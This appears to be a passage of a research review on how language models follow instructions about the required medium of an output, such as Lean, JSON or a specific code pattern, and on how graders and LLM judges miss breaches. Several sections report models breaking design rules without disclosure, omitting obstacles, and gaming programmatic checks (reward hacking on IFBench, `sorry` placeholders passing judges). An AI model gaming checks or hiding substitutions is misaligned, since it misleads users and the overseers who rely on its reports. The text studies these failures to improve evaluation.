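All the models in these comparisons came out between April 2024 and January 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from 2026, but a smaller comparison points the same way. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a task-management program three times from a description of its functions alone. The model built every function. Canedo also wanted the parts of the program to communicate only through a shared message channel, but none of the three programs had one. The description made the goal clear but did not imply this structure, which was one of many reasonable choices. An LLM judge gave the programs an average of 3 out of 10 for following the design constraints, compared with 8 when the prompt described the design in prose.

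Models also still seem to struggle with long lists of requirements. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, a study in which adding design constraints to a fixed specification lowered the performance of seven models by an average of 30 percentage points.

### Instructions, examples and existing files

A short explicit instruction is often enough to get a model to use the right medium. In *LM2Alloy* (2026), GPT-4o had to write specifications in Alloy, a formal language for describing systems. The prompts contained only a role, the source material and the line "Output ONLY valid Alloy code, no explanations," with no tutorial or example. GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid Alloy in every run, though this doesn't establish that the specifications were accurate.

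Researchers can test which kind of statement has more influence by making two of them conflict. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for its value at a point where the descriptions disagree. For instance, a sentence might tell the model to double a number and add 3, while a list of examples gives 6 for 1, 8 for 2 and 14 for 5, which fits doubling and adding 4. For an input of 10, an answer of 23 means the model followed the sentence, and 24 means it followed the examples.

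The benchmark has 550 such conflicts. For each pair of formats, the researchers swapped both the order of the descriptions and which function each one described, so that neither could explain the result. Among answers that matched one of the two descriptions, the preferences were:

| Conflict | Share following the first format |
|---|---|
| Formula against ordinary sentence | 87.5% |
| Formula against examples | 93.0% |
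| Ordinary sentence against examples | 77.8% |

So examples were the weakest kind of statement, but they are also harder to follow, since the model has to work out a rule that a sentence states directly. The advantage of sentences also varied widely between models. When examples conflicted with ordinary sentences, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 55.6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 3.0% of the time. Within each model family, the more capable versions tended to follow examples more often.

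An example of a medium is easier to interpret than a list of numbers because it shows the language or form. Still, the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues tested followed a written rule more reliably than a code sample. An example leaves open which of its features matter. A sample Lean proof could mean that the user wants Lean, a proof by induction, or just a short proof. The user can specify which in a sentence, so it makes sense to provide both an example and a written instruction.

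Models sometimes copy existing files instead of following an explicit instruction. Dubray asked seven models to write formal descriptions of the restaurant's payment software from its source code. One set of instructions required a JavaScript pattern called SAM and specified how to register each action. The restaurant's code also used SAM but registered its actions differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the code's method in all five attempts. As a result, none of the actions ran, and every description failed all 101 checks, although most of their logic was correct. Claude Fable 5 passed every check with the same instructions.

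Many medium requirements are prohibitions, such as "no library calls" or "do not edit the file directly", and users can easily forget to write them down. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants had to complete a detailed template before they prompted a model for code. The template has a separate entry for negative requirements. For a GPU kernel, that entry would list the operations the model may not leave to PyTorch.

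### Does the notation matter?

The same requirements can be written as prose, a diagram, a list of rules or code. Canedo tested whether the notation affects the result by giving the same information about a task-management program in five notations. Six models each built the program three times from each description. The program needed 25 routes, the addresses through which other software uses it. An automatic check counted how many of these each version contained, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each version out of 10.

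The table compares the results for prose with those for TypeScript contracts, which define the program's data and operations in the language the model has to write:

| Model | Routes built, prose | Routes built, TypeScript | Score, prose | Score, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 8.42 | 8.42 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 7.33 | 7.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 5.58 | 7.08 |
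| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 100% | 6.08 | 6.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 5.83 | 4.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 100% | 5.75 | 6.67 |

Notation hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 2.5 Flash built three times as many routes from TypeScript as from prose. Canedo attributes this to a weak model being able to implement a TypeScript contract directly, without first translating a description into code. The route counts are more convincing than the scores. With only three runs per combination, chance could explain many of the score differences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for a single notation ranged from 7.25 to 9.50. A second judge, GPT-5, agreed only moderately with the first.

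Dubray's experiment varied the output instead. The models described a payment system using SAM, TLA+ (a formal specification language) and a plain JavaScript function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The plain function did best or tied for best with all seven models. Mistral Large passed an average of 97.0% of the checks with it, 79.6% with SAM and 34.5% with TLA+. Dubray attributes the differences to the structure the instructions impose, not to the language, because each model tended to misunderstand the same rules in both languages. The evidence comes from one program and five attempts per combination. SAM produced the worst failures, although any bias would more likely have favoured it because Dubray invented it.

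The form of the input can carry over into the output. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) asked three models for formal specifications of 500 correct programs, which an automatic prover then tried to verify. In one case, the written requirement defined a sequence recursively, with each value depending on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 wrote a recursive specification, and the prover could not complete the proof. When given only the code, which used a direct formula, the model used that formula in the specification, and the proof succeeded at once.

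Across all three models, 38.2% of the syntactically correct specifications passed verification when the models were given only the code, compared with 30.6% when they were also given the requirement. The higher pass rate doesn't mean that leaving out the requirement is better, because a specification that repeats the code is easy to verify but would also repeat any mistake in the code.

More formal notation is not always better. *SpecFirst* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write a specification before it wrote the program, and compared plain sections with headings, a free format and a stricter template that used terms such as "MUST" and "GIVEN/WHEN/THEN". All three raised the share of tests passed on 50 tasks, but the plain sections with headings raised it most.

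The most carefully controlled test found no general effect from labelling the parts of a prompt. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) gave versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 short psychological theories to turn into equations. Half the prompts used connected prose, and the others put the same words under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "REQUIRED DIRECTION", which were supposed to make the two models' programs behave more alike. Panossian set the success criteria in advance and tested the programs from 320 requests by changing one input at a time and by changing two together. Only 19 of 108 criterion checks passed. In one kind of test, the programs did become somewhat more similar, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the method of analysis.

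Panossian measured agreement between models, not completeness or correctness, so the result is compatible with Canedo's. The studies suggest that notation helps most when it saves a weak model from having to translate. There is little reason to expect a leading model to follow "Prove it in Lean" more reliably if the user rewrites it as a formal rule.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also influence how models interpret incomplete requests. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in the Model Spec, and released the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection, "consider context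 carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. This guidance supports inferring from a pasted Rust file that the user wants a function written in Rust.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that when instructions conflict, models should respect the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority ones. The distinction is also useful for medium requirements. A Lean file that contains `sorry` may satisfy the letter of "give me a Lean file that compiles", but not the spirit if the user wanted a proof. Relying on the spirit is also risky, because a model could decide that the user only cares about speed and call a library instead of writing a GPU kernel.

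In the March article, OpenAI also distinguishes defaults of style, such as tone, which context alone can change, from defaults such as truthfulness, which change only if someone explicitly asks. So a casual request may be enough reason for a model to choose a looser format, but not to falsely claim that it checked a proof.

The March article mentions tools mainly in connection with side effects. Where possible, OpenAI wants models to choose reversible actions that are proportionate to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. For example, an agent that edits a presentation with a script while the user has it open risks such a surprise, even if the script is faster.

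Output that goes directly into another program needs a stricter format than a chat reply, because an introductory sentence can make it unreadable to the program. The first draft of the Model Spec, from 2024, included a setting for non-interactive use, in which OpenAI wanted models to return exactly the requested format and, by default, ask no clarifying questions. OpenAI's *introducing the model spec* also listed helping users "achieve their goals by following instructions" among its objectives. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 update retires much of the detailed style guidance. A developer who needs bare code or data is therefore safer stating the format and checking the output than relying on a general policy.

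Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the old and new versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. A request that leaves the medium open can be such a case, since the evidence about what the user wants may conflict. The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of its current models, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can produce behaviour that departs from it.

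### Allowing only valid tokens

An interface can enforce a medium by rejecting everything else. Panossian's software accepted only JSON, a format for structured data, and did not let the model retry if a field was missing or a term was unknown. All 320 replies were valid, but the labelled prompts still did not produce the expected agreement between models, so following the format did not determine the content.

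Constrained decoding prevents invalid output during writing, instead of rejecting it afterwards. It requires a grammar, which is a precise set of rules for what counts as well-formed text. The software then repeats these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The software uses the grammar to find the tokens that could still lead to a well-formed text.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.
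4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

The model can finish only where the grammar allows the text to end. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and allowed(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) × allowed(t) / Σ p(u) × allowed(u),

where the sum covers every token u. Suppose the output has to be JSON, which in this case must start with an opening brace. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.7, the brace 0.2 and everything else 0.1. After the filter, the brace has a probability of 1, and the friendly opening sentence can't appear.

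Constraining a model's output with a grammar guarantees correct syntax, provided that the grammar is right and the reply does not hit a length limit before it is complete, but it does not guarantee that the content is correct or useful. Some of Mistral Large's TLA+ descriptions in Dubray's experiment could not be parsed, and a grammar could have prevented that. Three others were well formed, so a grammar would have accepted them, but each included an action that could never happen. The model wrote one condition that gave a variable a new value and another that kept it unchanged, and in TLA+ both have to hold at once. The model seems to have treated the conditions as commands that run in order, as in an ordinary programming language.

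For the same reason, a grammar for Lean can't ensure that a file contains a proof. It would accept a function with no theorem, a theorem proved with `sorry`, or a valid proof of the wrong statement. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, so no filter could always restrict the model to tokens that can still lead to a complete proof. In practice, Lean has to check the finished text and return any errors to the model.

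Such feedback can also help with software. Canedo cites *CodeSpec*, in which models passed 71.8% of complex tasks when given design requirements as runnable checks, compared with 43.8% when given them as text.

### Does constrained decoding harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats make models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks. Stricter formats generally did more harm, although they sometimes helped with classification. The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison used poorly matched prompts. In its own runs on the same reasoning tasks, structured output did slightly better than free text. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and both sides used models that are now old.

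Part of the dispute concerns the order of the fields. In some of the JSON replies that Tam and colleagues examined, the answer came before the reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. A developer can fix this design fault in the format by putting the reasoning first.

The filter itself can also distort answers, because it considers only which tokens may come next. Suppose 500 people need to travel in buses that hold 40 each. The division gives 12.5, so they need 13 buses. Left to itself, a model might write "12.5" and then round up. But if the format accepts only a whole number, the probabilities could be as follows:

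| First token (invented figures) | Probability | Chance of stopping there | Unfiltered probability of this whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Among complete answers that the format accepts, the model gives 13 ten times the probability of 12. But the filter allows both "12" and "13" as first tokens, so the model starts with "12" nine times out of ten. The filter then forbids the decimal point that normally follows, so the number ends there and the output is 12, which is valid but wrong.

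Letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the final answer avoids most of this problem. In the bus example, the model could finish rounding before it had to produce a whole number. This works when the medium requirement applies only to the final result. If the user also needs the derivation in a strict form, the model may have to write it twice, once to find the answer and again in the required form.

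### When the required medium is unavailable

Sometimes a model cannot meet a clear medium requirement because, for example, Lean is not installed or an application has no menu command for the task. The model can then ask the user what to do, stop and report the problem, or deliver a substitute and say that it is one.

Asking makes sense if the likely cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of an interruption. Let p be the probability that the model's preferred choice is wrong, R the cost of redoing the work and c the cost of the question. Then the model should ask if

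p × R > c.

If there is a 10% chance of having to redo an hour's work, the expected loss is six minutes, so a question that takes the user two minutes is worthwhile. If the agent is working overnight and would have to wait until morning for an answer, asking causes a much longer delay. It could do the parts that don't depend on the answer and leave the question for later. A model also has to notice that a question is necessary, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity in requests.

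Stopping is better if a substitute would have no value or could do harm. For example, an agent that has to test whether a button works should report that it can't reach the button.

A substitute can be helpful if the user knows what it is. If Lean is unavailable, the model might deliver a prose induction with the note "I could not run Lean, so no program has checked this proof." The output still fails the medium requirement, but the user can decide whether to accept it. If the model merely called the proof "complete", the user would have to discover the problem. The current Model Spec covers this kind of disclosure because, according to Newsroom America, it calls for models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about.

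Models do not always disclose such a change. In Canedo's experiment, a new comment had to trigger a notification to the person responsible for the task. The part of the program that handled comments had no information about who that was, and the design rules barred it from querying the part that did. In the best solutions, another part of the program passed the information along. In some of the versions it wrote from the prose description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead broke the rule without saying so.

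OpenAI reported a related problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Users can write a similar instruction, such as "If you cannot do this in Lean, tell me before you try anything else."

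## Why graders and judges miss the wrong medium

A clear instruction such as "Prove it in Lean" affects a model's training or its benchmark score only if the grader checks for Lean. A grader receives some part of what the model did, answers one or more questions about it, and turns the answers into a score. Evidence that the model used the wrong medium can be lost at any of these steps.

### Where a breach gets lost

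Suppose a model answers the odd-number request with the Python loop and the sentence "so the claim is true". A script that extracts only "true" and compares it with a stored answer gives the loop the same mark as the induction. OSWorld's checks of a computer's final state have the same limit, as do the final-answer scores that missed tool-induced myopia. A better judge would not help, because it would still receive only the final answer or state.

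A judge that reads the whole output can still miss that the medium is wrong if its rubric covers only whether the conclusion is correct and the explanation is clear. General-purpose rubrics tend to leave out the medium because they include only criteria that apply to many tasks. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep following instructions over 50-turn conversations. It uses only constraints that make sense for at least 70% of a sample of tasks, and gives "Your answer must include a Python function definition" as an example of one that applies too narrowly. This filter suits a test of general conversation, but it removes many requirements about languages and tools.

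Even when a grader catches a response in the wrong medium, the overall score can hide it. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy from compliance and point out that a model can have either without the other. But they score each response by the share of its constraints that it meets. Their prompts contain 10.5 constraints on average, so ignoring a requirement to answer in JSON typically lowers the score by about a tenth, as much as writing one sentence that is too long.

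### An average that passes the loop

In this invented example, a judge scores two answers to the odd-number request on five criteria, and an answer passes if its average score is at least 0.8. One answer is the loop with a tidy explanation, and the other is a correct proof by induction in clumsy prose.

| Point on the checklist | Python loop | Clumsy induction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right conclusion | 1 | 1 |
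| Contains no calculation error | 1 | 1 |
| Defines its notation | 1 | 0 |
| Is easy to read | 1 | 0 |
| Gives an argument for every n | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| goal(o) × medium(o) | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The average passes the loop and fails the proof, while the product does the reverse. With k equally weighted points, an output that fails only on the medium scores 1 − 1/k. It passes a mark of t whenever

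k ≥ 1 / (1 − t).

At a pass mark of 0.8, five points are enough, and every point that someone adds to the checklist makes the breach cheaper.

Giving the medium more weight helps up to a point. If the medium has weight w and the pass mark is t, an output that is perfect except for its medium scores 1 − w, so it fails only if w is greater than 1 − t. With a weight of 0.25 and the other four points sharing the rest equally, the loop scores 0.75 and fails. But the induction scores only 0.625, so reinforcement learning that compares attempts with each other, with no pass mark, would still favour the loop.

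*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM judges, counts one response as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. It does not compare averages. By that rule, neither answer in the table beats the other. This avoids an arbitrary verdict, but someone who needs a proof has a reason to prefer the induction, and only a rule that treats the medium as essential captures that reason.

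### When the grader checks only the medium

Graders can also go wrong by ignoring the goal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examined IFBench, a benchmark that adds a constraint to an ordinary request and checks the constraint with a program. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program passed this answer, but the judges rated it 2.00.

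Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues used this check as the reward when training small models in five configurations. On average, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

They explain the missing part of the reward with Bayes's rule:

p(response | request, constraint) ∝ p(constraint | request, response) × p(response | request)

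The first factor on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, and the second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request. The program measures only the first. To estimate the second, Yoon and colleagues calculate the probability that the original model assigns to the response when given the request without the constraint. Directly rewarding high likelihood led to repeated phrases, which are very predictable. Their method, CALIF, therefore gives a small bonus only when the likelihood falls within a range set by two of the original model's answers, one with the constraint and one without, and a response above that range earns nothing.

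CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, less than half the gain from the simpler reward. It has the advantage of needing no additional judge. But it may suit medium requirements poorly, because an answer in the model's default medium will often be more likely, given the request alone, than one in the required medium. The bonus could then work against the requirement.

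### Graders that are lenient on purpose

Some researchers set the medium aside because they want to measure something else. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can investigate a cyberattack by querying a database of security logs and submitting a short answer, such as an internet address. The agents often found the answer but ignored the template for submitting it. Exact string matching would fail an agent that wrote "The final answer is" before the address, or one that gave an email address containing the correct user name.

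Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a lenient judge, to measure investigation instead of "secondary abilities such as strict formatting". The judge also accepts an answer that names two candidates if one of them is right, because security experts considered it helpful to narrow the search to two. When the researchers reviewed a random sample of 163 results by hand, they agreed with the judge every time. They attribute this largely to the answers being single strings, which are easy to judge.

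But they also propose the environment for reinforcement learning, where this leniency would matter more. An agent could earn the full reward for naming two addresses when the question asks for one. Wrong answers can earn partial credit for containing earlier findings, 0.4 for the last step before the answer and 0.16 for the step before that. Training could therefore teach agents to add extra candidates to their answers. If another program blocked every address in the answer, it would also block an innocent one. The environment also supports string matching, which would be safer for that use if the template is well designed.

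*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) studies how faithfully models translate textbook statements into Lean. The models must write only the theorem's statement and put `sorry` in place of a proof. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are told to "ignore the proof/body entirely" and compare the meaning of the Lean statement with the original. An output counts as faithful if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9 out of 10.

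The instruction makes sense because the proof is not part of the task. But if someone reused the same judges to reward Lean proofs, a correct statement followed by `sorry` could get full marks. The acceptance rule also doesn't check whether the output contains only a statement, so a faithful statement with an unwanted proof attached would pass. Models specialised in proving often wrote proofs or proof-like reasoning even though the prompt asked for bare statements, but most of their outputs failed for other reasons.

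*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a more limited kind of leniency. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, asks for proofs in a very simple formal language. The checker tolerates small surface deviations and identifies the first substantive error. A strict checker would give zero to both a model with a good plan but faulty notation and a model with no plan. With the tolerant checker, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often plan proofs well even when they write them out badly.

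ProofGrid still requires a proof, so a Python program would not pass. Its designers avoided tasks that models could easily solve with code, so models have much less incentive to substitute a program. If the tolerant checker were used as a reward, it would mainly hide departures from the exact proof language. Those are formatting errors if the software can fix them mechanically, but they matter if the user's own proof checker is strict.

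### Can judges detect a breach when asked?

The best reason for optimism comes from the test that Canaverde and colleagues ran to choose their judge. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each wrote one answer that was supposed to satisfy the constraint and one that was supposed to violate it. Four candidate judges then assessed the answers, one constraint at a time:

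| Judge | Violations detected | Compliant answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 98.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |

The judges missed fewer than 2% of the violations, and their more common mistake was rejecting compliant answers. This is evidence against the idea that LLM judges simply overlook violations.

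But the models wrote these violations on request, so many were probably blatant. It is also easier to break a constraint deliberately than to satisfy one, and the researchers inspected only some of the answers, so wrong labels could explain part of the lower figure for compliance. The choice of constraints also favoured the judges, because three of the four had helped to filter the pool, and that filtering removed constraints on which those three often disagreed.

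Violations that arise naturally seem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 responses from 16 models to 842 instructions and determined, mostly by human annotation, which constraints each response met. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.909 on constraints that the responses followed and 0.681 on those they violated. Human reviewers scored 0.923 and 0.744. Only about a quarter of the cases were violations, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class, so the gap between Gemini and the human reviewers on the same cases is better evidence of a weakness in the judge than Gemini's lower score on violations.

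The same study supports asking about constraints separately. Judges' rankings of responses agreed better with the human ranking when they used a checklist than when they compared whole responses. With the checklist, the rank correlation rose from 0.270 to 0.422 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.456 to 0.519 for GPT-5-mini.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at detecting failures. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints on natural responses as met, partly met or not met. Since 555 were met, a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only 3 of the 11 judge configurations did better than that, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. The judges were weaker on unmet constraints and weakest on partly met ones, which most judges labelled "yes" more often than "partial".

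This weakness matters for substitutions. A judge checking for Lean will probably notice a file of Python instead, much as the judges noticed the deliberate violations. A search presented as a derivation, or a program that leaves half its operations to PyTorch, is closer to the partial cases that judges tend to excuse.

### Correct and attractive answers

An answer in the wrong medium still has the right result, and it may be better written than one in the required medium. A good test of judges would therefore use answers that break an instruction but are attractive in other ways.

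LLMBar, an early test of this kind from 2024, has 419 pairs of responses. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that style misleads judges into favouring answers that follow the instruction less well. The test is easier for newer models, and Wen and colleagues describe it as approaching saturation.

RewardBench 2 tests LLM judges and reward models, which score answers during training. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six groups, one of which covers precise instruction following. In that group, a judge has to pick the one good response out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that models scored about 20 points lower on the whole benchmark than on its predecessor. The instruction-following cases in RewardBench 2 use constraints that a program can check, and Wen and colleagues now consider these close to saturation too.

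*MM-Eval* (2024), which tests judges in 18 human languages and includes a subset called Language Hallucination, found that judges scored good answers too low and bad answers too high in languages with little training data. A grader may therefore penalise a model for answering in the language the user required, even when the model uses it well.

The newer benchmarks don't fully replace LLMBar. To isolate instruction following, Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the response that broke a constraint was better in other respects, such as style or writing quality. This also removed the conflict that a substitution creates.

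No study appears to have directly measured how often judges accept a correct result in the wrong medium. Such a test would need matched answers, such as a polished Python check and a plain proof by induction for the same claim. Researchers could then vary whether the rubric mentions the medium and whether the judge knows that the final answer is correct. The wrong-medium answers should come from models that were trying to do the task, since deliberate violations may be too easy to spot.

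### What a rejection is worth

Detecting nearly every breach is not enough if a judge also rejects many good outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that contain a breach, m the share of breaches that the judge misses, and f the share of good outputs that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of rejections that are justified:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

In Canaverde and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-120B detected 98.8% of violations and wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant answers. If those rates held elsewhere, the value of its rejections would depend heavily on how common breaches are:

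| Outputs with a breach | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|
| 30% | 79% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they had two newer models, one with access to Lean, review the translations that the judges had rejected. For seven earlier systems, the reviewers classified 132 of 145 rejections as real translation errors. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after the judge GPT-5.2, they classified only 4 of 54 that way. The reviewers missed about one in six errors on a set with human labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, but these problems are too small to explain such a large difference.

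A judge that was useful for a weak model can therefore produce mostly false alarms for a strong one. If developers use its verdicts as a reward, they may discourage good outputs more often than substitutions.

### Rules, language models and people

Each kind of grader has different strengths:

| Grader | Cost | Coverage | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Very low once someone has written the rule | Conditions that a program can decide, such as a file type or a forbidden call | Empty answers and token compliance |
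| LLM judge | At least one model call for each output | Almost any requirement that fits into a question | Partial breaches, and breaches that the rubric does not mention |
| Human reviewer | Skilled time, often from several people | Anything the reviewer understands | Small gaps in long or technical outputs |

A rule is the obvious choice when it can determine whether an output meets the requirement. In one case from Lee and colleagues, a model had to write two sentences without the letter "e" and produced "A fox hops near a lone tree". One line of code reliably detects the forbidden letter. But a rule that looks for Triton code also passes a GPU kernel that only copies PyTorch's result, which is why Woo and colleagues added an LLM judge for TritonRL.

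LLM judges are more flexible but less stable. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the same questions five times, with some randomness in how it chose tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 5.2% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7%, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. A second judge may add little. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted in Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted 1,309. The researchers caution that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make similar mistakes.

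Human reviewers make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers grade 59 translations by another system, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. The automatic criterion matched the majority on 91.5%. In a separate set, most reviewers accepted a Lean statement that was missing the condition a ≤ b and was false without it. Lean confirmed the error. Human review also takes too much labor to apply to every attempt in a training run. Wen and colleagues needed 22 students for their annotation, with two people judging each response and a third making spot checks.

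### Testing the medium first

These results suggest a grader that treats the medium as a separate condition and checks it before the result. For the request "Prove in Lean that the first n odd numbers sum to n²", it could work as follows:

1. Before grading, someone writes the medium requirement as a yes-or-no question: "Does the file contain a complete Lean proof?"
2. The grader receives the full file, not just the model's statement that the proof is finished.
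3. A program compiles the file, confirms that it contains a theorem, and uses `#print axioms` to rule out `sorry`, added axioms and reliance on compiled code.
4. If the file passes, an LLM judge compares the theorem's statement with the request.
5. The output is acceptable only if it passes both the medium check and the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues' judge would work well at step 4. Its instruction to ignore the proof does no harm there, because Lean has already checked the proof.

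When a task asks for a prose derivation, a judge must also check the medium, because no simple rule can recognise an argument. The judge could answer one question, such as "Does the text give a reason that covers every n?", and quote the relevant passage. It should not be told at this stage whether the final answer is correct, so that a right answer can't make up for a missing argument. This precaution is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether the order of the checks changes judges' verdicts. Answers that the judge labels "partial" could go to a person.

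Running the cheap checks first also saves money, because outputs that fail them never reach the judge. If the request doesn't require a particular medium, the grader starts by evaluating the result.

The main drawback of this design is its strictness. Suppose a request has three medium requirements and a judge correctly confirms compliance 88.3% of the time, like GPT-oss-120B. If its errors are independent, a compliant output passes all three checks only 0.883³ ≈ 69% of the time. Rules should therefore check as many requirements as possible. As with the GPU kernels, a strict check also works in training only if the model sometimes passes it. Developers can have people regularly review samples of both accepted and rejected outputs to see whether the judge's errors have changed.
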